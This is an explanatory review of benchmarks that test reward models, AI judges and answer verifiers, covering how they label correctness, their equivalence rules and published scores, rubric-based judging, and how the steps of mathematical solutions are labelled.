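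All 32 responses to a prompt come from the same model, so a scorer can't easily succeed by recognising one model's style. The errors are mistakes the model made while trying to answer correctly. In 2024 the highest-scoring trained reward model, again Athene-RM-70B, picked the correct response in 69% of pairs on average. No scorer in the published comparison got above 63% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which, judging by its name, favours longer responses, averaged 46% and scored only 31% on programming, so length was not a sign of correctness in these pairs.

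The checkers look only at final answers, so a lucky guess on a multiple-choice question counts as correct even if the reasoning is nonsense. Frick and colleagues tried to limit this by discarding most prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses were right. The lower limit only partly solves the problem, because a model that guesses blindly among four options is right 25% of the time, and many of its lucky answers would remain in the benchmark. A reward model that gave such an answer a low score for its bad reasoning could then be marked wrong.

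Tan, Zhuang and Montgomery (2024) built *JudgeBench* to test language models used as judges, arguing that researchers rarely examined the reliability of these judges and that more sophisticated responses need stronger ones. They converted existing difficult datasets into pairs of responses on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, with labels based on objective correctness. A review, *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), describes a set of 350 pairs. Each judge sees every pair twice, in opposite orders, because many judges favour a response based on its position.

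Many strong models of 2024, including GPT-4o, did only slightly better than guessing on JudgeBench. The review gives 59–64% for reward models. GPT-4o was nevertheless among the best judges on PPE's preference half, so a model can predict which response users will like without being able to tell which of two difficult solutions is right. These results are two years old, though, and describe the judges of that time.

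### How RewardBench 2 labels its six domains

Scores on RewardBench rose so high that little room remained to separate the best reward models. Malik and colleagues built a harder successor, RewardBench 2, in 2025. Leading models scored about 20 points lower on it, partly because each item has four responses instead of two, so guessing succeeds less often. The 1,865 prompts fall into six domains, each with its own labelling method.

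The **factuality** domain (475 prompts) tests whether a scorer can spot false statements. Some of the false responses contain natural errors, and others contain subtle errors that the team instructed a model to insert. GPT-4o labelled each response as accurate or inaccurate, and the team grouped one accurate response with three inaccurate ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate response in each group, and the team discarded the roughly 30% of groups where this pick differed from GPT-4o's label. This second check is better evidence that the winner is correct than that the other three are false, but the score depends only on the winner. When the team tried different mixtures, natural errors were harder for reward models. Using only natural errors would have left too few prompts, so the final version includes both kinds.

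For **precise instruction following** (160 prompts), the team added to each question a requirement that a program can verify, such as answering without the letter "u". One prompt asks for the root meaning of "politics", with an emoji at the end of every sentence, and only one of the four similar responses has all its emojis in place. A good explanation with a missing emoji could be more useful than a poor one that obeys the rule, so the team took all four responses from the same model to keep their general quality similar. They also dropped requirements that tended to ruin the writing, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet, and checked by hand that obeying the rule had not made the chosen response worse.

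The **mathematics** domain (183 prompts) uses questions ranging from middle-school geometry to university calculus and chemistry. The prompts came from users, so they had no official answers. The team sampled five responses from each of eight models and took the most common final answer as provisionally correct. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, then compared every response with that answer. This comparison was not very reliable because answers to users' questions often differ in units or rounding, or are whole sentences, so the team checked all the items by hand. In the triangle example, the three wrong responses all conclude that the triangle is obtuse, so a scorer that detects this error can reject all three.

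**Safety** (450 prompts) starts from CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model should decline at least in part. GPT-4o judged the responses using rubrics specific to each type of request, and the team then verified every item. Most recent models refused the requests properly, so the team needed older or deliberately less cautious models and some simple jailbreaks to get enough bad responses. In one item, the user asks for a detailed guide to building a tattoo gun at home. The chosen response declines and warns of infection, while the other three give instructions.

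Malik and colleagues count this as correctness, but the label depends on a policy about what a model should do. A careful hobbyist could reasonably prefer the instructions. The team recognised this difficulty and left out types of request on which developers' policies vary, including questions about subjective matters and requests that treat the model as a person. The remaining labels are easier to defend, but a high score shows little about how a reward model handles disputed cases.

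**Focus** (495 prompts) tests whether a response addresses the user's question. A language model rewrote each user's prompt to ask something slightly different, and the responses to the rewritten prompts serve as the rejected responses. One user asked for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. The rejected responses instead describe the effects on international relations, the environmental damage and the shift in American public opinion. The team checked the method rather than each item, so some labels could be wrong. There are probably few such errors, since the best reward model chose the labelled response 98.4% of the time and would normally get a mislabelled item wrong.

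The **ties** domain (102 prompts) has questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow," which has seven. The team wrote the items by hand with some help from AI models, and verified them manually. A reward model should score every correct answer above every incorrect one, without scoring red much higher than green. Preference benchmarks usually discard pairs that people consider equal, but this domain is designed to test them.

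The domains draw on different pools of models. Malik and colleagues varied the models because they found, after asking eight models to answer 977 prompts, that reward models tend to rank responses from the language model they were built on, or from its relatives, somewhat higher than other reward models do. If a single model had written all the responses that the benchmark counts as correct, reward models built on it would have had an unfair advantage.

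### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The table gives the highest score in each domain among the leading models that Malik and colleagues list. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

| Domain | Basis of the label | Highest score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Agreement between two model judges | 87.2% | LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b |
| Precise instruction following | A program checks the requirement | 66.3% | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B |
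| Mathematics | Majority vote, then manual checks | 89.8% | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Safety | Rubrics, then manual checks | 96.9% | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 |
| Focus | Wrong responses answer a rewritten prompt | 98.4% | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B |
| Ties | Written and verified by hand | 90.6 | LMUnit-llama3.1-70b |

The ties figure also takes account of the gaps between scores, so it is not a percentage of correct choices. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest average over the six domains, 84.1, despite having only 8 billion parameters. It scored 77.6% in mathematics, well below Gemini 2.5 Pro's 89.8%, but beat Gemini on focus, where Gemini scored 80.5%. Skywork's lead in instruction following, 66% to Gemini's 61.9%, could be chance, because that domain has only 160 prompts and the standard error on Skywork's score is nearly four percentage points.

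Reward models with similar averages can also differ widely in individual categories. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from the same Llama base model on two different collections of preferences. Their averages were 69.4 and 70.5, but the first model scored 75.4% on factuality and 76.2% on focus, while the second scored 62.5% and 92.3%. A developer who wanted to reduce false statements would do much better with the first, even though its average is lower.

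Cao and colleagues report a broader but less detailed result for 21 judges available in 2026, which range from under 1 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. Their pairs come from 17 sources. Six have benchmark labels, including JudgeBench, RewardBench 2 and PPE's correctness half, and the other eleven record human or AI preferences. Before any adjustment of their priorities, the judges agreed with the labels 66.5% of the time on average. This figure can't be compared directly with the RewardBench 2 scores in the table, because guessing succeeds half the time on pairs and the average includes some very small models.

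### What correctness labels leave out

Correctness labels can't distinguish between responses that are all correct. A clear proof and a barely readable one get the same label, as do a tactful medical explanation and a blunt one. In training, a reward model constantly has to rank such responses, especially when the policy is right on most attempts. RewardBench 2 includes open-ended requests in its focus domain, but the wrong responses there answer a different question, so a reward model can score 98% without showing that it can choose the best of four relevant essays.

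The labels also don't record how serious an error is. A response with the wrong year for a cricket match gets the same label as one with a dangerous drug dose. Someone choosing between two flawed responses would want the less harmful one, but an item with one right answer and three wrong ones doesn't test how a scorer ranks the wrong ones.

Benchmark construction also tends to remove cases where good qualities conflict. Malik and colleagues removed both instructions that made the writing worse and safety questions on which people disagree, because neither would have given a defensible label. Those decisions were sensible for an accuracy test, but developers use reward models partly to decide how much quality to give up for obedience, or how much help to give up for caution.

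Reward models' rankings can also depend on which kind of label is used. Malik and colleagues ran 17 of their own reward models on several benchmarks and found that RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.95 with PPE's correctness half and 0.89 with its preference half. These correlations are high partly because three of the 17 models were deliberately trained on reversed preferences to make them poor, and would rank near the bottom on almost any benchmark. Without those three, the published scores give correlations of about 0.81 with the correctness half and 0.46 with the preference half.

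The second figure is uncertain because the 14 remaining models are within four points of each other on the preference half, so small errors could change their order. Even so, either kind of label is enough to detect a broken reward model, but choosing among decent ones depends much more on whether the developer wants responses that users prefer or responses that are correct.

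## Benchmarks with a reference answer

A verifier that has a reference answer only needs to decide whether the response reaches the same answer, without solving the question itself. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025) prints a typical prompt for this task, which instructs a language model to treat the reference as always correct, compare only the final answers, and accept a matching answer even if the reasoning is wrong.

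Even with these instructions, the verifier has to decide which differences between two answers matter.

### When two answers count as the same

Some answers differ only in notation. Li and colleagues give the examples of 1.6 × 10⁶ and 16 × 10⁵, which are the same number, and HOOC–COO⁻ and HC₂O₄⁻, which are two formulas for the same ion. Another of their pairs, y = 2x + 1 and x = y/2 − 1, contains two different equations that look like rearrangements of each other. Solving the second for y gives y = 2x + 2.

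Yan and colleagues found that language models often reject a correct expression because it is not simplified. One of their questions asks for the range of a hyperbola's eccentricity e. The reference answer is e ≥ (1 + √5)/2, and the response is e ≥ √((3 + √5)/2). Squaring (1 + √5)/2 gives (6 + 2√5)/4, or (3 + √5)/2, so the two bounds are equal. A verifier has to do this algebra to determine that the answers match.

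If an equation has the solutions 1 and −2, a response can give them in either order, but Yan and colleagues found that judges often rejected answers that reversed the reference answer's order. Judges still shouldn't ignore order altogether, because (1, −2) and (−2, 1) are different points.

Whether a response matches the reference can depend on the question. *CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) points out that an equivalent formula is normally correct but should fail when the task is to simplify an expression. For example, "6x/3" equals 2x but doesn't answer "Simplify 6x/3". When a reference lists several acceptable answers, a response needs to match only one, unless the question asks for all the solutions. *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) gives the example of 1 + 3.14 and 1 + π, which differ in an exact calculation but may be interchangeable in an applied problem that expects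 a rounded value.

Whether a unit matters also depends on context. Yan and colleagues prompt their judges to ignore "irrelevant details such as units", so the judges must decide when a unit is relevant. Omitting the unit may be harmless when the question already specifies metres, but writing "kilometres" instead changes the answer.

A response can also contain the right result but end with the wrong one. Yan and colleagues include a question about how many positive and negative integers 12 is a multiple of. The response finds six positive integers and six negative ones, 12 in total, but gives 6 as its final answer. Yan and colleagues label it "incorrect", and Li and colleagues apply the same rule to such cases. Yan and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that a binary label gives no credit for the correct work.

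Answers in ordinary language can be even harder to judge. Another of their questions asks whether an investigation team had sufficient resources, and the reference answer is "no". The response begins with "No" but then says the context doesn't provide enough information to tell. It is labelled "correct", although it arguably declined to answer and matched the reference only in its first word.

### VerifyBench by answer type

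Yan and colleagues collected questions with reference answers from 41 sources (16 in mathematics, 21 in logic and four in general reasoning). They left out proofs and open-ended questions and sorted the rest by answer type into numbers, expressions, multiple choice and strings (answers in words). Llama-3.3-70B provisionally marked responses to the questions, and people then checked the marks. The finished benchmark has 250 questions of each type, each with one correct and one incorrect response. This gives 2,000 responses to judge, and a verifier that always gives the same verdict scores 50%.

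In the companion set, VerifyBench-Hard, 291 of the 1,000 responses are correct and the rest are incorrect. Multiple-choice questions account for 430 responses and expressions for 88.

The table shows the percentage accuracy of selected verifiers, first on the main benchmark and then on the hard set. Math-Verify is a rule-based program that parses mathematical answers and tests whether they are equal. The next three are general language models with a prompt, and the last two were trained specifically as verifiers.

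| Verifier | Numbers | Expressions | Multiple choice | Strings | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 85.6 / 84.5 | 75.6 / 83.0 | 55.0 / 68.4 | 51.6 / 78.3 | 67.0 / 76.0 |
| GPT-4o | 94.8 / 71.4 | 90.2 / 65.9 | 96.8 / 75.4 | 90.8 / 71.3 | 93.2 / 72.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 95.2 / 71.0 | 91.6 / 62.5 | 93.6 / 75.6 | 87.6 / 71.7 | 92.0 / 72.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 98.0 / 84.1 | 94.8 / 80.7 | 99.2 / 92.6 | 91.4 / 86.1 | 95.9 / 87.9 |
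| xVerify-0.5B-I | 79.6 / 60.3 | 74.4 / 62.5 | 88.8 / 91.9 | 87.2 / 77.8 | 82.5 / 78.1 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 94.2 / 80.6 | 89.8 / 83.0 | 96.8 / 95.6 | 89.4 / 83.5 | 92.6 / 87.9 |

On the main benchmark, the rules do reasonably well on numbers but barely better than chance on strings. A program can check that 1/2 equals 0.5 more easily than that two sentences mean the same thing. General models handle all four types, even fairly small models such as Qwen3-4B, which scores 92%. Accuracy falls quickly below 4 billion parameters, to 81.1% for Qwen3-1.7B and 61.0% for Llama-3.2-3B.

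Yan and colleagues divided the four types into 18 subtypes to find where judges go wrong. The next table compares three general models' scores on the hardest subtypes with their average scores for the whole type.

| Answer type or subtype | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4o | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All numbers | 97.6 | 94.8 | 88.8 |
| Several values in any order | 96.8 | 87.1 | 79.0 |
| All expressions | 94.0 | 90.2 | 77.8 |
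| Formulas | 91.5 | 84.6 | 67.7 |
| Equations | 87.5 | 78.1 | 70.3 |
| All multiple choice | 99.0 | 96.8 | 88.4 |
| More than one option correct | 98.2 | 94.1 | 78.0 |
| All strings | 92.6 | 90.8 | 78.0 |
| Same meaning in other words | 90.4 | 85.3 | 69.9 |

All three models have difficulty with the same subtypes, those where a correct answer can take many forms. The individual figures are rough because some subtypes have only about 60 responses. GPT-4o's drop on lists of values, from 94.8% to 87.1%, amounts to about five responses. Llama-3.3-70B's low scores also show why people had to check its provisional labels.

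Some of the remaining errors may be in the labels. In the hyperbola example, a gpt-oss model worked through the algebra and accepted the response, but the published label is "incorrect". That label appears to be wrong, because the question's conditions give e² − e − 1 ≥ 0, whose solution for positive e is the range in the response. One question in the hard set asks for the second derivative of cos x − sin x at π/6. The response correctly gives (1 − √3)/2, but the label is again "incorrect", so either the label or the reference behind it seems to be mistaken.

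Two doubtful labels among a dozen published examples don't give an error rate for the whole benchmark, especially because the authors chose some of the examples where a judge disagreed with the label. But doubtful labels matter when a verifier's accuracy is high. A verifier with 96.75% accuracy disagrees with 65 of the 2,000 labels, and someone would have to reread those 65 cases to know how many are the verifier's mistakes.

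### Reading the scores on the hard set

The highest accuracy on VerifyBench-Hard in the paper's results table is 87.9%, reached by both gpt-oss-120b and CompassVerifier-32B. The paper's text gives the highest as 72.4%, which is Qwen3-4B's score. That sentence may have been written before the stronger models were added. The 72.4% figure understates what verifiers could do on this benchmark in 2025 by more than 15 points.

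A verifier that rejects everything is a more useful baseline. It would score 70.9% on the hard set, because 70.9% of the responses are incorrect. Only eight of the 21 general models that Yan and colleagues tested scored higher, and GPT-4o did so by less than two points. Zhao and colleagues report 70.8% for exact text matching, which accepts almost nothing. Because most responses in the hard set are incorrect, Math-Verify can also score higher there than on the main set without being any better at recognising correct answers.

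All seven trained verifiers scored above 70.9%. Even xVerify-0.5B-I, with half a billion parameters, outscored GPT-4o on the hard set, although GPT-4o was more than ten points ahead on the main benchmark. One likely reason is that xVerify is stricter. Yan and colleagues observe that larger models tend to accept wrong answers, and a stricter verifier scores higher when most answers in the set are wrong. The other likely reason is that the set contains only items that general models had disagreed about. Overall accuracy can't separate the two explanations, so a developer would need to see how many correct responses each verifier rejects.

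Scores have risen since. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-Mini in August 2026 with the benchmark's official prompt and report 96.3% on the main set and 90.3% on the hard one. Their system, AutoVerifier, which combines rules with a language model, reached 96.8% and 92.4%. Starting from 5,000 labelled examples, it groups the model's recurring mistakes and turns some of them into small programs that return "correct", "incorrect" or no verdict. It keeps only the programs that make no new errors on the examples. GPT-5.4-Mini judges the responses for which no program gives a verdict.

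Across four benchmarks, adding the programs raised the model's average accuracy by 1.8 points over using AutoVerifier's prompt alone, and made 32% of the calls to the model unnecessary. On the main set, the next-best verifier, CoSineVerifier-Tool-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that can run calculations, scored 96.6%, judging three fewer responses correctly than AutoVerifier. The main set therefore leaves little room to rank the best verifiers. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) still uses the hard set, taking 316 of its items for a new test.

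### What the reference contributes

When Yan and colleagues withheld the reference answer, most judges scored about 5 to 19 points lower, and their ranking changed. Qwen3-4B fell from 92.0% to 74.4%, and Llama-3.3-70B fell from 83.3% to 75.0%. The smaller model's large lead at comparing answers with a reference disappeared when the judges had to work out whether an answer was right. A developer choosing a verifier for training with known answers could therefore make a poor choice by relying on a reference-free benchmark.

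The models that lost the least accuracy may still rely on the reference. Llama-3.2-3B lost only 5.6 points, but it started at 61.0%, not far above chance.

Yan and colleagues also ran six reward models that don't use references. They tested whether each model scored a question's correct response above its incorrect one. Accuracy ranged from 62.4% to 78.0%, where guessing would give 50%. Scores on the original RewardBench, which mixes chat, safety and reasoning, were a poor guide to accuracy on this set. The four general reward models scored between 88.5% and 93.3% on RewardBench but at most 69.6% here. The two specialised models scored lower than the general ones on RewardBench, at 82.1% and 75.5%, but higher here, at 78.0% and 75.9%.

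### Science questions under four conditions

For the 3,989 science and mathematics questions in Li and colleagues' VerifyBench, the annotators worked to equivalence rules that differ by subject:

- In mathematics and physics, they paid attention to units and notation. Physics answers had to have consistent dimensions, but valid conversions were acceptable, so 500 centimetres could match 5 metres.
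- In chemistry, names and formulas counted as equivalent, and so did systematic and common names. "Ethanoic acid" could match "acetic acid".
- In biology, technical, everyday and Latin terms were interchangeable if they were accurate.
- In all subjects, capital letters, spelling and formatting didn't matter, and "alpha" matched "α".

These rules are more explicit than a general instruction to ignore irrelevant details, and they make it easier to see why a verifier failed. They can still conflict with a particular question. For example, if a question asks for the systematic name of a compound, the common name doesn't answer it. The guidelines allow for this by telling annotators to consider the question's requirements as well as the reference.

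Li and colleagues then tested the verifier under four conditions, combining two kinds of input with two output limits. The verifier always receives the question and the reference answer, along with either the complete response or only the boxed final answer extracted from it. It can write up to 8 tokens, enough for little more than a verdict, or up to 4,000, enough to reason first.

The Qwen3 models write out their reasoning before they reach a verdict, so they produced no valid verdicts within the 8-token limit. The xVerify models answer directly, and a longer limit makes almost no difference to them. xVerify-9B-C scored 91.0% under the 8-token limit and 90.9% under the longer one when it saw the complete response. Its score under the 8-token limit fell to 89.1% when it saw only the extracted answer.

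Whether trained verifiers are more accurate depends on the condition, although the paper concludes that they consistently are. With complete responses and the short limit, xVerify-9B-C was well ahead of the best general model, Qwen2.5-32B, at 85.3%. When the models had room to reason about the same responses, Qwen3-14B was narrowly first at 91.1%. Trained verifiers therefore have a clear advantage when verdicts must be quick, which matters in training because a slow verifier can take as much computing as generating the responses. When speed matters less, neither kind has a clear advantage.

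The share of correct responses that a verifier accepts can be more informative than its accuracy. With complete responses and the long limit, xVerify-8B-I had an accuracy of 81.6% in mathematics but accepted only 55.8% of the correct responses. Its accuracy was still that high because most of the mathematics responses were wrong. If it were used in training, it would not reward nearly half of a policy's correct mathematics answers. Qwen3-14B accepted 80.1% of the correct responses and had a higher accuracy, 85.4%.

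The acceptance rates of two xVerify models are swapped between the paper's two tables, so at least one table is wrong. The overall averages match the subject scores only if biology has about a quarter of the weight of each other subject, and the biology percentages suggest about 250 responses rather than the 1,000 the paper describes. Comparisons within one subject are safer than the overall ranking.

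The published figures also imply that about 88% of the physics responses were correct, compared with about 36% in mathematics. A verifier would therefore score about 88% in physics by accepting every response, and about 64% in mathematics by rejecting every response. This makes xVerify-9B-C's 94.0% in physics less impressive than it looks beside its 82.8% in mathematics.

### Adding a third verdict

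Liu and colleagues built VerifierBench alongside their trained verifier, CompassVerifier. They gathered over 1.3 million responses from more than 50 models on 15 datasets and removed the easy cases in two stages. First, they had three Qwen2.5 models judge each response without reasoning and dropped the responses on which the models agreed. Then they had DeepSeek-V3 judge the remaining responses several times with different prompts. Cases with consistent verdicts went into the training data, and people labelled those still in dispute. Most of the test set comes from these disputed cases, so, like VerifyBench-Hard, it over-represents responses that confuse certain judges.

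The labels are "correct", "incorrect" and "invalid". The "invalid" label covers about 7% of the test set, including responses that break off, repeat themselves or refuse to answer, and faulty questions, such as ambiguous ones and those with a wrong reference answer. In a two-label benchmark, a right answer to a question with a wrong reference would either count as incorrect or have to be removed. The third label lets developers find such items and leave them out of a model's score.

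The drawback is that "invalid" covers faults in both the response and the question. A training reward should distinguish a policy that rambles until it runs out of space from one that contradicts a wrong reference, since the second may have answered correctly. A verifier can't detect a wrong reference if its prompt says that the reference is always correct, as the prompt in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* does.

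Liu and colleagues excluded proofs, open-ended problems and numerical answers for which the acceptable margin of error was unclear. This makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes disputes that arise in practice, such as whether 1 + 3.14 matches 1 + π. They also asked annotators to explain their verdicts and used the explanations to identify more than 30 recurring types of mistake, including failing to reject an unsimplified answer.

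The xVerify models also came with their own benchmark. According to Liu and colleagues, the developers trained these small verifiers to reproduce GPT-4o's abilities as a judge. A verifier's own benchmark is likely to resemble its training data, so tests by other teams are better evidence of how it handles unfamiliar answers. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, xVerify-8B-I scored 92.0% on Yan and colleagues' main benchmark, 83.1% on the hard set and 80.8% on VerifierBench.

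CompassVerifier scored 90.8% on VerifierBench, ten points above xVerify-8B-I, but led it by only about five points on VerifyBench-Hard. Liu and colleagues kept test items out of CompassVerifier's training data, but the training data and test items came from the same collection and went through the same filtering process. Familiarity with that material could account for some of the larger lead on VerifierBench.

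### Rubrics where no single answer exists

Requests for advice or for a piece of writing have no reference answer. Developers can instead give the judge a rubric, which describes what to look for but determines the verdict less directly than a reference answer would.

In *RubricBench* (March 2026), Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tested how much the source of the rubric matters. They selected 1,147 pairs of responses from existing benchmarks, including PPE and RewardBench 2, and kept the original preference labels. Chat makes up 36.5% of the pairs, and coding and science make up nearly a quarter each. The rest cover instruction following and safety.

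People wrote a rubric for each request without seeing the responses, so they couldn't tailor it to the winning response. Each rubric has two to ten yes-or-no checks. Some come straight from the request, and others are requirements a sensible reader would infer. For example, a walking tour for elderly people needs rest breaks and accessible routes even if the user doesn't mention them.

One user wrote "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" without giving an interest rate. A single deposit of 120,000, compounded annually for 30 years, would grow to about 291,000 at 3% and about 519,000 at 5%. The human-written rubric required a response to notice that the rate was missing, ask for it and avoid a calculation based on guesses. A rubric written by a model instead checked the arithmetic under whatever assumptions the response had made. The judge using that rubric preferred a response that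 assumed 3% to one that asked for the rate, which contradicted the label.

Zhang and colleagues ran the same judges with no rubric, with a rubric the judge wrote, and with the human rubric. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each judge agreed with the label.

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
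| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

Two judges without a rubric scored below the 50% expected from guessing, largely because of how Zhang and colleagues chose the pairs. They looked for cases in which the worse response was at least one and a half times as long, better formatted or more confident in tone. They also looked for complicated requests and ones on which judges' reasoning went wrong. The low scores therefore show how judges handle misleading pairs, and are weak evidence of how often they err on ordinary ones.

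The comparison between rubrics is stronger evidence, because the pairs stay the same. Judges scored 22 to 28 points higher with human rubrics than with their own. Extra computing did not close the gap. When GPT-4o-mini sampled 32 rubrics instead of 4, its accuracy fell slightly, from 48.0% to 46.8%. Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% with only two checks from each human rubric.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that models can apply good criteria but are bad at choosing them. They compared rubrics from five automatic methods with the human rubrics. The methods recovered between 26% and 54% of the human checks, and between 54% and 76% of their own checks matched nothing in the human rubric. They call these unmatched checks "hallucinations", which is too strong, because the human rubrics contain only requirements that the annotators considered essential. An unmatched check may be reasonable but less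 important.

The gap could also arise because a human rubric gives the judge the criteria people considered important, and the benchmark then measures agreement with people's preferences. Human rubrics would probably raise scores somewhat even if the judge's own criteria were defensible. In the savings example, some users would rather have an estimate at a stated rate than a question. The effect is clearest in safety, where Gemini-3-Flash scored between 25% and 29% with model-written rubrics and about 90% with human ones. Scores that far below chance suggest that the judge was consistently applying a different policy on when to refuse. There are only about 80 safety items, though.

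Even with human rubrics, the best judge disagreed with about 15% of the labels. Sometimes it identified a failure but chose the response anyway. For example, one rubric required a complete replacement for a piece of code, and the judge wrote that a response didn't supply one but still chose it for its better explanation. In other cases both responses passed every check, and the judge had to choose on some other basis. A plain list of checks doesn't show which requirement matters most or how to break a tie.

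Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Rubrics* that model-written rubrics can also lower scores on less selective benchmarks. On RewardBench 2, Qwen3-8B scored 57.0% without a rubric and 50.6% with its own. The stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained 0.4 points on RewardBench 2 with rubrics but lost 1.7 on the original RewardBench. In a sample of Qwen3-8B's failures, the most common problems were missing criteria (34.2%) and criteria that were too rigid or irrelevant (24.1%).

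Yue and colleagues attribute these failures mainly to writing the rubric before seeing the responses. That can't be the whole explanation, because the people who wrote the RubricBench rubrics hadn't seen the responses either, and their rubrics helped every judge.

Yue and colleagues instead write one reusable set of instructions for each type of task, using 100 labelled examples. The instructions describe how to compare responses and which qualities take priority, so the judge doesn't need a new rubric for each request. They raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's average across five of RewardBench 2's six domains from 68.3% to 86.8%. However, the labelled examples came from the same benchmark, so the judge may have improved partly by learning how its builders assign labels. Testing the same instructions on requests from a developer's own users would show how much of the gain carries over.

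## Labelling the steps of a mathematical solution

Grading with a rubric or a reference answer produces one verdict on the whole response. To label a solution step by step, benchmark builders must first decide where each step begins and ends, what counts as an error, and how to treat steps that follow from an earlier mistake. Teams that make different choices can label the same solution differently.

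### Where a step begins and ends

Language models usually put blank lines between the paragraphs of a solution, and many researchers treat each paragraph as a step. Zheng and colleagues found this too irregular when they built ProcessBench. Some solutions had so many blank lines that a step was only a fragment of an argument, while others put several stages of reasoning in one paragraph. The researchers removed all the line breaks and asked Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to divide the text again without rewording it. The model changed the content of fewer than 0.5% of the solutions, and they removed those whose final answers had changed. Any smaller changes would do little harm, because the annotators read the new version.

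For Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues instead told the proof-writing models to enclose each step in tags. This leaves the text as the model wrote it, but the size of a step depends on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote more steps than GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

How a solution is divided into steps matters most when a benchmark counts every step separately. A proof in 20 short steps then has four times the weight of the same proof in five long ones. If the scorer only has to find the first wrong step, each solution counts once. A finer division still gives the scorer more chances to name a neighbouring step by mistake.

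### What counts as an error

Zheng and colleagues gave their annotators four broad kinds of error: wrong calculations or formulas, invalid deductions, misunderstood concepts, and missing conditions or justifications. They didn't ask annotators to record the kind of error, because they considered sorting errors this way impractical.

One ProcessBench problem is to find a whole number n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. Qwen2-7B-Instruct's solution correctly subtracts 360° to get cos 208°. Step 2 (counting from 0) then replaces 208° with −28°, using the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ). For example, cos 30° is about 0.87, while cos 150° is about −0.87. The correct identity, cos θ = cos(360° − θ), gives n = 152. The annotators therefore labelled the solution 2.

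Hard2Verify has a stricter standard for justification. When a step used a theorem, the annotators had to check that the theorem's conditions held and that the solution applied it properly. They could accept a claim that a second case "follows by a similar argument", but only after checking that the argument carried over.

Verifiers can easily miss gaps of this kind. In a solution to an algebra problem from the 2023 shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general result but proved it for only one input. The annotators rejected the step because two polynomials that are equal at a single point aren't necessarily identical. Seed-OSS-36B, one of the stronger open models that Pandit and colleagues tested, accepted the step without mentioning the gap.

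A missing argument can also be hard to place, since the faulty part isn't in the text. Suppose a proof about all real numbers treats positive and negative numbers separately, but its argument for positive numbers works only for integers. Pandit and colleagues had annotators mark the step that concludes the positive case. If a proof leaves out a whole case, such as zero, no step covers that case, so they had annotators mark the proof's last step. A verifier that instead marked the step setting up the two cases would not match this label, even though it had found the right fault.

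### Steps that follow from a mistake

To explain the difficulty, Zheng and colleagues describe a solution that calculates x = 2 when x should be 3, and then uses the 2 correctly. This could happen in the problem "If 3x − 4 = 5 and 2y = 8, what is xy?" The correct values are x = 3 and y = 4, so xy = 12. The table shows the labels that a solution with the wrong x would receive under three rules.

| Step | First error only | Each step on its own | Everything after the error is wrong |
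|---|---|---|---|
| 0: 3x = 9 | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| 1: x = 2 | First error | Wrong | Wrong |
| 2: 2y = 8, so y = 4 | No label | Correct | Wrong |
| 3: xy = 2 × 4 = 8 | No label | Correct | Wrong |

Judging each step on its own shows where the reasoning failed and gives the solver credit for the correct multiplication in step 3. But it labels "xy = 8" as correct, although that is the wrong answer to the problem. If a developer used these labels as rewards, three of the four steps would earn a reward.

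*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by labelling the solution so far instead of the single step. A partial solution that contains an error still contains it after another step, so every label from the first wrong step onwards is "wrong". These labels carry the same information as the number of the first wrong step. However, they lead to different scores if a benchmark counts each step separately, because an error in the first step of a ten-step solution then counts ten times and an error in the last step counts once.

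Pandit and colleagues use a variant in which a step is wrong if it contains an error or depends on one. In an example from their guidelines, a solution claims that 1 + 1 = 3 and then adds 5 to get 8. Both steps count as wrong, even though 3 + 5 is 8. In the table's example, step 3 would be labelled wrong under this rule, but step 2 would be labelled correct because y = 4 doesn't depend on x. The rule is closer to how a mathematician would read the solution, but annotators have to trace which earlier results each step uses, which can be difficult in a long proof.

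None of these rules handles self-correction well. Suppose the solution continued with a step 4: "Check: 3 × 2 is 6, not 9, so x = 3 and xy = 12." The first error would still be in step 1, and Jia and colleagues' rule would still count the whole solution as wrong, even though step 4 corrects the mistake. They leave self-correction out of their main analysis, but models that reason at length before answering often revise earlier work.

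Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, allow for such repairs. Their process reward model estimates two probabilities for each step: that it would "break" a solution that was valid so far, and that it would "repair" one with an unresolved error. If p is the probability that the solution was valid before the step, the probability afterwards is

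p × (1 − break) + (1 − p) × repair

For example, suppose p is 0.05 after the wrong value of x, and the checking step has a break probability of 0.02 and a repair probability of 0.90. The new value of p is 0.05 × 0.98 + 0.95 × 0.90, or about 0.90. Multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct, as Lightman and colleagues did, would instead keep the result at or below 0.05.

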